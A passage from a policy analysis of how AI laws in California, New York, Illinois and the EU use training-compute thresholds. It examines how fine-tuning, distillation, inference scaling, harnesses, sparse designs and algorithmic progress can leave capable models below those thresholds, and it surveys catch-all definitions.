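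| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Much as in New York, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | January 2027, audits later |

In Europe, exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". The provider can contest it, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. In the American states, 10²⁶ is part of the definition of a "frontier model". Staff of the California State Assembly noted that legislators had narrowed SB 53 by leaving out models below the threshold. In the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

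Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The text that passed the state senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in January 2028. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from an order President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report models above that threshold to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

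None of these laws bans a model. A developer that crosses a threshold may continue if it does the testing and publishes the documents. The New York and Illinois laws come closest to a ban, because they forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until they have filed their disclosure statement and paid a charge, though this is closer to registration than to prohibition. New York's original act also prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed this provision in March 2026. The federal government came closer to a ban in January 2025, when it announced export controls on the parameters of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it abandoned them that May.

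The comparison with drugs and guns is loose. A drug user who switches to an unlisted compound avoids prison, while a developer who stays under 10²⁶ operations in California avoids some paperwork and penalties of up to $1 million a violation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses an estimate of about $100 million for training at that scale, and few companies would weaken so expensive a product to escape these duties. But reusing earlier work saves money, and a cheaper method can take a developer below the threshold whether or not it meant to avoid the law. Deliberate avoidance would become more likely if a legislature attached a licence requirement or a ban to the same threshold.

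### Adding up the training

Developers train a model in stages. They first pre-train it on a huge body of text, which gives it its general abilities. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed.

Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for everything afterwards. Neither figure reaches 10²⁶, but together they make 1.1 × 10²⁶. Whether the law applies depends on whether it adds them:

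| Law | Does later training count? | Is this model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | The order did not say | Unclear |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Only for a model already above 10²⁶ | Apparently not |
| California, New York and Illinois now | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, on pre-training alone |

SB 1047, California's earlier attempt at such a law, addressed fine-tuning only for models it already covered. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original run together with that used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York and Illinois copied the wording. The European act counts "cumulative" compute, and its preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written.

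Adding up computation works well when one company does all the training. But one company might publish a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and an unconnected company might download it and add 2 × 10²⁵. The state definitions still make the result a frontier model. However, a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done that alone. On this reading, nobody has to report on the model. A court might instead count the first company's computation toward the second's total, because the definition says to include the original run. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

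Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, which many developers keep secret, the guidelines use a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk. A modifier who passes that mark takes on all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

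Pistillo and Villalobos derive a lower figure of 15% from a scaling law. They take a model's prediction error on unfamiliar text to be proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. The error varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they look for an improvement of 2%, which is unlikely to be chance. Cutting the error to 98% of its former level requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, and they round this 14.4% increase up to 15%. Only fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original compute, in one go or in instalments, would count towards the threshold.

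They prefer this to counting all fine-tuning because most fine-tuning is small and harmless. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Some fine-tuning also makes models safer, and a law that counted it would discourage that work. If 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, 15% of that compute costs about $15 million, so only large organisations would pass the mark.

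The 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the example are 22% of the pre-training compute and would count under their rule. If the company had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ instead, that would be 13% and would not count, even though the total of 1.02 × 10²⁶ exceeds California's threshold.

The derivation shows only that an improvement is detectable, not that a model with a 2% lower error can do anything new or dangerous. The scaling law also describes pre-training on general text, while fine-tuning usually aims at particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge a case in which extra training that used 0.1% to 1% of the original computation greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks. A threshold of 15% or one third would miss that case. They cite a 2023 paper for their remark that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much computation as pre-training, but developers have since put far more computation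 into reinforcement learning.

### Enlarging a model

A developer can also add parameters to a trained model and then train the larger model. The new parameters start untrained or with values derived from the old ones. The larger model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained.

Adding up all the training operations doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train from scratch, but growing it from a smaller model takes half that, including the smaller model's training. The total is then 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the American threshold, even though the finished model is as good as one trained from scratch with enough compute to exceed it.

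Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which expansion saved between 20% and 76% of the computation. They suggest lowering the threshold to match whenever a developer uses the method, to 5 × 10²⁵ in the United States or, more cautiously, 2 × 10²⁵. The experiments are a poor basis for choosing between those figures. The 76% saving came from an image-recognition model, while the same method saved 39% on BERT, an early language model, and 60% on a small GPT-type model. All of these models are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than those the laws concern, and nobody knows whether the savings hold at that scale. A 20% saving would justify a threshold of 8 × 10²⁵ and a 76% saving would justify 2.4 × 10²⁵, a more than threefold difference.

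### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher answers many questions, often showing its working, and the student learns to produce similar answers. This costs less than training from scratch because the teacher's answers are cleaner and more useful than most text on the web. The teacher may also have learned its methods through expensive trial and error that the student can skip.

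Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this way can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. Some of their evidence compares the sizes of student and teacher models rather than the compute needed to train them to equal performance. In their direct comparisons of training compute, the best distilled models needed 60% less than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold reduction. Their other figures near ten come from related methods in reinforcement learning, where researchers reused trained agents to speed up the training of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos say that none of the experiments behind their estimates were designed to measure such savings. The tenfold figure is probably best read as a guess about a good case.

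Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses it to generate training text with another 10²⁴ FLOP, and trains a student model on that text with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The student's total training compute depends heavily on which of these steps are counted.

| What the rule counts | Student's figure | Line | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | No |
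| The same, plus writing the text | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | No |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 1.41 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Training and text, with a line ten times lower for reused models | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Yes |

The European preamble counts synthetic data, as in the second row, although Europe's own threshold is lower. Pistillo and Villalobos propose the approach in the last row or, alternatively, covering every student model whose teacher is above the threshold.

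Another worry is that a developer might train a large teacher model, never release it, and sell only the student. The American state laws partly deal with this, because they apply to anyone who has trained a frontier model, released or not, and large developers must summarize for the state the risks of using such models internally. But the student is not a frontier model, so its release requires no report. The European definition excludes models used for research or development before their release, so it might not cover an unreleased teacher at all.

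### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) did include a rule for student models. It defined a frontier model as either one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computation, or one distilled from such a model for more than $5 million. At the price given earlier, $5 million buys about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The student model in the example would have cost about $20 million, so the act would have covered it.

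Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley, the amendments removed the act's distillation and cost tests and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The amended act counts training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If a developer fine-tunes an existing model on a teacher's answers, the act counts the existing model's earlier training but not the teacher's.

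New York probably lost less than it seems, because the clause had several gaps:

- It covered only "supervised" learning, in which the student copies examples. It did not clearly cover reinforcement learning in which the teacher grades the student's attempts.
- The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". This would have brought in the kind of dispute that surrounds "substantially similar" in drug law.
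- The teacher had to be a frontier model by the 10²⁶ test, so a student's own student would have escaped.
- The duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had a covered model and no obligations.

In practice, the clause would mainly have reached large developers selling compact versions of their own models.

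### Whose computation counts

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, try to settle such questions before a developer can exploit them. Their seven principles are:

- *Everything spent.* Count all the computation and money that a developer puts into a project, including training a teacher, preparing data, and versions that it tried and discarded.
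- *Free resources.* Leave out models and data that others have openly published.
- *Safety work.* Leave out activities that only reduce risks to society, if the developer can show that they don't also improve the model's abilities.
- *Estimates.* Accept reasonable ones where exact figures are unavailable.
- *Itemised reports.* Make developers justify each estimate and exemption in a document that officials can audit.
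- *Separate thresholds.* Apply the rules if either cost or computation passes its limit.
- *Regular updates.* Revise the limits and the counting rules as the technology changes.

Separate thresholds for computation and spending matter because developers can trade one for the other. Human-written data is expensive but takes no computation to produce, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot. SB 1047 and New York's original act covered a model only if it exceeded both limits, which made them easier to escape.

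The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies, has recommended a much narrower count that includes only the complete training run of the final model and leaves out abandoned versions. Casper and colleagues object that a developer could then move much of the work into activities that don't count. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million did not include training the model that taught it. They say this teacher was R1, a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length. But DeepSeek built the published R1 from V3, so the teacher must have been an earlier member of the R1 series. The accounting is even harder because each family helped to produce the other.

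The exemption for free resources is the most debatable of the seven. Casper and colleagues argue that the resources used to build a published model are often impossible to trace, and that anyone can already use what the model offers. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in the previous six months, so that it can't publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count. But some methods let a student model outperform its teacher. In one reinforcement-learning experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, a student trained this way outperformed a model trained from scratch by 42%. A developer could also train a student on several published models at once, and the exemption would leave all of that teaching out of the count.

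### How close the copies come

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, examined early attempts at distillation, in which small models were trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, which earned them high ratings from human judges, but their accuracy hardly improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

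Distilling a model's reasoning worked better. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. They started from models that Alibaba and Meta had already published. DeepSeek tested them on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without a teacher. These are the percentages each got right:

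| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| No teacher, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The teacher's examples closed 78% of the gap between R1 and the same model without them in mathematics, 66% in programming and 43% in science. Science questions depend more on stored knowledge, and a small model may have less room for it. Random guessing would score 25 on the science test, so the smallest student's score there suggests it had learned little. DeepSeek ran these tests itself and reported only a few skills, but it is plausible that a student with a twentieth of the teacher's parameters would come close on well-defined problems and lag more elsewhere.

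### The disputes over distillation

DeepSeek was distilling its own model, which is uncontroversial. The disputes concern companies that train on answers collected from a competitor's model through its public service, usually against the terms of use. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In April a US House committee called it highly likely. In September, when *Nature* published their R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledged that the web pages they used for pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

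Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made a much more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a use that New York's clause on supervised learning might not have covered.

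The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the student models. In April 2026 the White House's science office accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full performance, but said they can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Chinese officials rejected the accusation.

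Distillation of this kind would add very little to the compute counted toward a threshold. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and each token took 10¹² operations, the total would be 3.2 × 10²² operations, or 0.03% of the American threshold and 0.3% of the European one. Counting the teacher's training as well would make a difference, but the student's developer usually doesn't know how much compute that training used, and the teacher's owner may not know that the student exists.

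## Inference, scaffolding and more efficient designs

Distilling another company's model still takes some training, which a regulator can count towards a compute threshold. But a finished model can become more capable without further training if its users spend more computation on each answer or write better software around it. Developers also keep finding designs that reach the same ability with less training compute, so a threshold can stop working even if nobody tries to avoid it.

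### More computation for each answer

A model can use more inference compute in several ways, such as writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or attempting the same problem a hundred times while a program keeps the attempt that passes a check. Neither adds to the training compute that European and American laws count.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this threatens to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He offered a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten:

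effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of effective training compute when run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. It should then perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. The 0.7 is a rough average from research suggesting that ten times the inference compute is worth between three and ten times the pre-training compute, which would put this model anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

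Extra inference is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but much cheaper for someone with one important task. If a user has a model generate 100 million tokens on a single problem, at 10¹² operations each, the total is 10²⁰ operations. That would take one H100 chip roughly three days, and it is a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the model in Ord's example. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon needs strong performance on only a few questions, so they don't care what it would cost to serve the public.

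Lawmakers can't easily count inference towards the threshold. Ord points out that the thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas the amount of inference depends on how someone uses a model. A developer knows at release how much compute it used for training, but if it publishes the model, it can't know how much inference other people will run. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models whose later training lets them make good use of extra inference, though he admits that this would make the line less clear.

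By October that year his position had softened. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says that inference "complicates" compute thresholds but that governments needn't abandon them. Heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too, so they will probably remain the most capable. Current methods also tend to reach a plateau, beyond which more computation doesn't help. But developers were already pushing the plateau back. On a set of puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

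### What a tenfold saving costs

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the argument against published results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He did this work during a fellowship at an institute that has proposed a treaty banning large training runs. He matched models' test scores with estimates of their training compute, grouped the results by how many tokens the models had generated, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. The tests covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, very hard exam questions and reasoning over long documents.

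In every half-year of releases he examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. At any given number of tokens, the models with more training compute scored higher. Inference could still replace some training, but he estimates that a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude). His worked example gives a lower figure. To score 70% on GPQA, a science test, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300, a difference of about 14 times (1.16 orders of magnitude).

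| Source of the estimate | Extra inference for 10 times less training | Extra inference for 100 times less |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023 | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | 720 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's headline figure | 25 times | 630 times |
| His GPQA example | 14 times | 210 times |

The last column applies each rate twice. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, claims that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ with enough inference. These rates make that possible, but only if the smaller model doesn't plateau first, and Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that it often would.

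His figures may also overstate the computation that substitution takes, because he counts tokens instead of operations. Under the usual recipe for training, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many parameters, so each of its tokens takes about three times as much computation. The smaller model uses 14 times as many tokens, but these would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation. This estimate is rough because recent models depart from the recipe.

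How well inference substitutes for training compute also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from generating more tokens as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. So inference seems to be a weaker substitute on the hardest problems, which are probably the ones that worry regulators most, although this evidence comes from only two models.

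Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus may partly reflect his choice of tests, and he did not study repeated attempts. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gave models much larger token budgets on hacking tasks, where they can run code and see whether it worked. They solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. In simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount, so going from 50 million to 100 million tokens helped about as much as going from 5 million to 10 million. By contrast, on a medical test all the models levelled off within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

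Even on the network attacks, inference didn't make up for using an older model. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in one attack, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) completed 9.8. A 59% improvement would have raised GPT-4o's average to 2.7 steps.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi presents DeepSeek's R1 as a real case of a model that escaped a threshold through inference. DeepSeek used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and R1 matched the results that OpenAI had reported for o1. The comparison shows that a developer could build a strong reasoning model below the threshold, and DeepSeek's efficient design probably explains much of that. It doesn't show that R1 replaced training with inference, because o1 also reasons at length before answering.

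### Turning answers into training data

Developers can also use inference to make training data. A model that reasons for a long time, or makes many attempts, gives better answers than it would straight away. The developer then trains a new model to give those answers directly, runs it at length to get even better ones, and repeats the process.

In each round of training, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself, using a long search to choose every move, and then learned to predict those moves. Within three days it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it played at the level of a human professional even without the search. Most tasks people give language models lack the clear win or loss that a game of Go has. When Ord described this method in 2025, he knew of no laboratory that had made it work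 for language models.

Ruiloba Portilla finds this use of inference more worrying than longer answers, though he says his evidence is circumstantial. Developers are building models with fewer parameters than is usually recommended, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of getting a given score on a broad set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, though his other ways of averaging give factors from 27 to 32,000. Both trends make good synthetic data cheaper, but neither is evidence that anyone is running the full loop.

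Europe's act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, while the American state definitions don't mention it. Suppose a developer wants a model to generate a trillion tokens of training text, at 10¹² operations per token. Generating the text once takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which hardly affects the total. If the model writes a hundred drafts for each one the developer keeps, generating them takes 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the European threshold and enough on its own to reach the American one, if American law counts it.

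### The software around the model

A model does little work by itself. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software that decides what input the model receives, which tools it can use, how much of its earlier work it can access, and when it should try again or stop.

In September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available.

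Those two scores come from different effort settings. At the highest setting, the weaker harness scored 62.7% and the better one 98.6%. At the low setting, they scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The better harness also cost less at the highest setting, $17,332 against $26,098. The large gain in performance took less inference, so even a rule that counted inference would not have captured it.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

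OpenAI wants its models to score well, and it can fairly say that the official harness removed something its models were trained to use. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions. A regulator needs to know what a user could get out of the model, so the higher score is more relevant.

Harnesses also matter outside puzzle games. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same 100 software-repair tasks with three harnesses. The simplest could not recover from errors. The most complete compressed old material, checked the model's work at every step, and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

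| Test | Model | Weaker harness | Stronger harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle games, highest effort | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Puzzle games, public set | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Software repair | GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% |
| Software repair | GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% |
| Software repair | Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the model shifted the software results by 2.5 to 5 points, less than changing the harness did. This comparison overstates the harness's relative importance, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models of similar ability.

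Other tests have found that scaffolds have almost no effect on performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the elaborate coding tools sold by Anthropic and OpenAI with the general-purpose scaffolds that METR, a research group, uses for its own tests. Neither commercial tool did significantly better. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models with three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while the choice of model explained 2.7% and the task 32%. The scaffold did affect how many tokens a model used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

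These results are compatible. Any competent scaffold seems to get most of what a model can do, and the large gains come from replacing one that handicaps the model. Better scaffolds may also have less to add than they once did. On a standard set of programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 models scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). But nobody can know when a model is released whether a much better scaffold is possible. A better scaffold can change what someone can do with an unchanged model, just as a better home workshop can change what someone can do with an unfinished gun part.

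### Sparse models and other architectures

Training compute also depends on the model's design. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. A sparse model, usually called a mixture of experts, divides many of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. The earlier formula then becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

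DeepSeek's V3, from which it built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a dense model of the same size on the same text would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the European threshold. The sparse model is not as good as that dense one would be, but it generally does better than a dense model with only 37 billion parameters. Developers adopted sparse designs because they cost less to train and run.

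Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compare each token with the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. Their model of about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on language tests. Such results may not hold at the scale the laws cover. If they did, a threshold based on transformers would be too high for the new design.

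### Training spread over many sites

Splitting a training run between data centres doesn't reduce the computation, so it doesn't take a model below a legal threshold, but it could make the total easier to hide. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required data centres to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The policy newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional) points out that a developer could divide the work among several data centres and stay below the limit at each. For instance, it could split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into four parts of 2.5 × 10²⁵. But nobody knew in 2024 whether developers could split training across data centres with different owners. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) adds that training spread across sites is hard to measure, which might give a developer an excuse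 for not knowing that it had crossed the European threshold.

The computers in a training run have to keep exchanging updates, and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside one building. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but it owned them and had fast links between them. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread across three continents. The run used a trillion tokens of text and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between machines, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so it may be easier to spread out.

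A developer that secretly trained a covered model this way would be breaking the law, like a dealer who hides heroin. But the law doesn't apply at all to a sparse model trained below the threshold.

### How quickly a threshold ages

Better designs, cleaner data and improved training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Estimates of this algorithmic progress range from about threefold to sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI, found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on language tests had halved about every eight months. Its range was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction a year.

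If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, it takes 1/log₁₀(r) years to fall tenfold. At three times a year that is about 2.1 years, and at six times about 1.3. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP when a law is passed would later need:

| Years after the law | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
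| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP dates from October 2023. On these estimates, a developer could by October 2026 have matched the capabilities that much training compute would have produced in 2023, while staying well below even the European threshold. But the estimates come mostly from general tests of language ability, and progress on any particular dangerous skill could be faster or slower.

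Some newer models have also beaten older ones with less training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from more pre-training, and it expected GPT-6 to take more compute again. According to Hyperdimensional, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests in 2024, 18 months after its release.

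Whether governments should lower the threshold every year depends on which models they want to cover. To keep covering every model with a certain ability, the threshold has to fall by a factor of three to six each year. To cover only the leading developers, it has to rise, because they increased their pre-training compute about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. After two years at those rates, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would need to be about 10²⁵ or lower to keep covering the same ability, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ to cover only the leading developers. The lower threshold would bring in many small companies, and the higher one would leave out models that had seemed alarming two years before.

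### Avoidance and ordinary progress

No developer is publicly known to have limited a training run, or relied on inference instead, to stay below a legal threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes "FLOP-gaming" as something companies might do, and Ord and Ansari likewise describe what the methods make possible.

Avoidance of the compute thresholds would be hard to detect because most developers keep their training compute secret. Nvidia, by contrast, published the specifications of its H20 chip, so anyone could see that it scored 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a stricter limit began. If developers disclosed their totals, a cluster of models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations would be similar evidence. But the current duties are so light that there may be little avoidance.

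The evidence for ordinary progress is much stronger. Developers wanted cheaper training and better products, and sparse designs, reasoning models and improved harnesses gave them both. DeepSeek had a further reason to use less compute, because American export rules limited the chips it could buy. Those rules, which were meant to slow Chinese AI, may have encouraged the methods that let DeepSeek train a strong model below the European threshold.

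A government can respond to avoidance by counting more kinds of computation or by penalising developers who arrange their work to escape the rules. Neither measure helps when a developer has found a method that needs less compute and has reported its compute honestly. In that case, the government has to change the threshold or stop relying on it. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act, and under California's law, a state department recommends updates each year.

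## Catch-all rules for AI: similar performance, capability tests and company size

Even if a government amends a compute threshold every year, there is a gap between the day a cheaper training method appears and the day the number changes. Legislators and researchers have therefore tried to write rules that reach a dangerous model however little compute it took. They mostly agree that the most advanced systems need a legal category of their own. But as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, the names they use for it ("dual-use foundation models", "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", "frontier models") are not synonyms. The rules also differ in who decides whether a model is covered and how early its developer can find out:

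| Rule | What brings a developer in | Who decides | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, spring 2024 draft | A model expected to perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 | The developer, then perhaps a court | Before training, as a forecast |
| EU designation | Capabilities or impact equal to those of models above the threshold | The European Commission | When the Commission decides |
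| Developers' own frameworks | A dangerous ability, such as hacking well-defended systems | The company | After testing |
| Company-based triggers | Revenue or spending | The company, from its accounts | Usually well before training |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer, with international inspectors checking | Before training |

### Performing like a 2024 model

SB 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to check whether their models could help someone cause a catastrophe, and to take precautions. A model was covered if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill also had what amounted to an analogue clause. An early version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, added models that developers could reasonably expect to have "similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks. By May 2024 the clause covered any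 model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

Because its date was fixed, the clause would have kept up with progress without amendment. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would have been enough to bring a developer under the clause by 2026.

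The clause resembled the effect half of the American drug test, with no condition about structure. It was harder to apply in one respect, because developers had no reference model. A chemist can test a new cannabinoid against a sample of JWH-018, but in May 2024 no publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations, so developers would have had to compare a model they had not yet trained with an estimate of a hypothetical one. Even with a real reference model, someone would have had to choose the benchmarks and decide how close counted as similar. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 7 points below its teacher in mathematics and 9 below in science, and the clause provided no way to decide whether that is similar.

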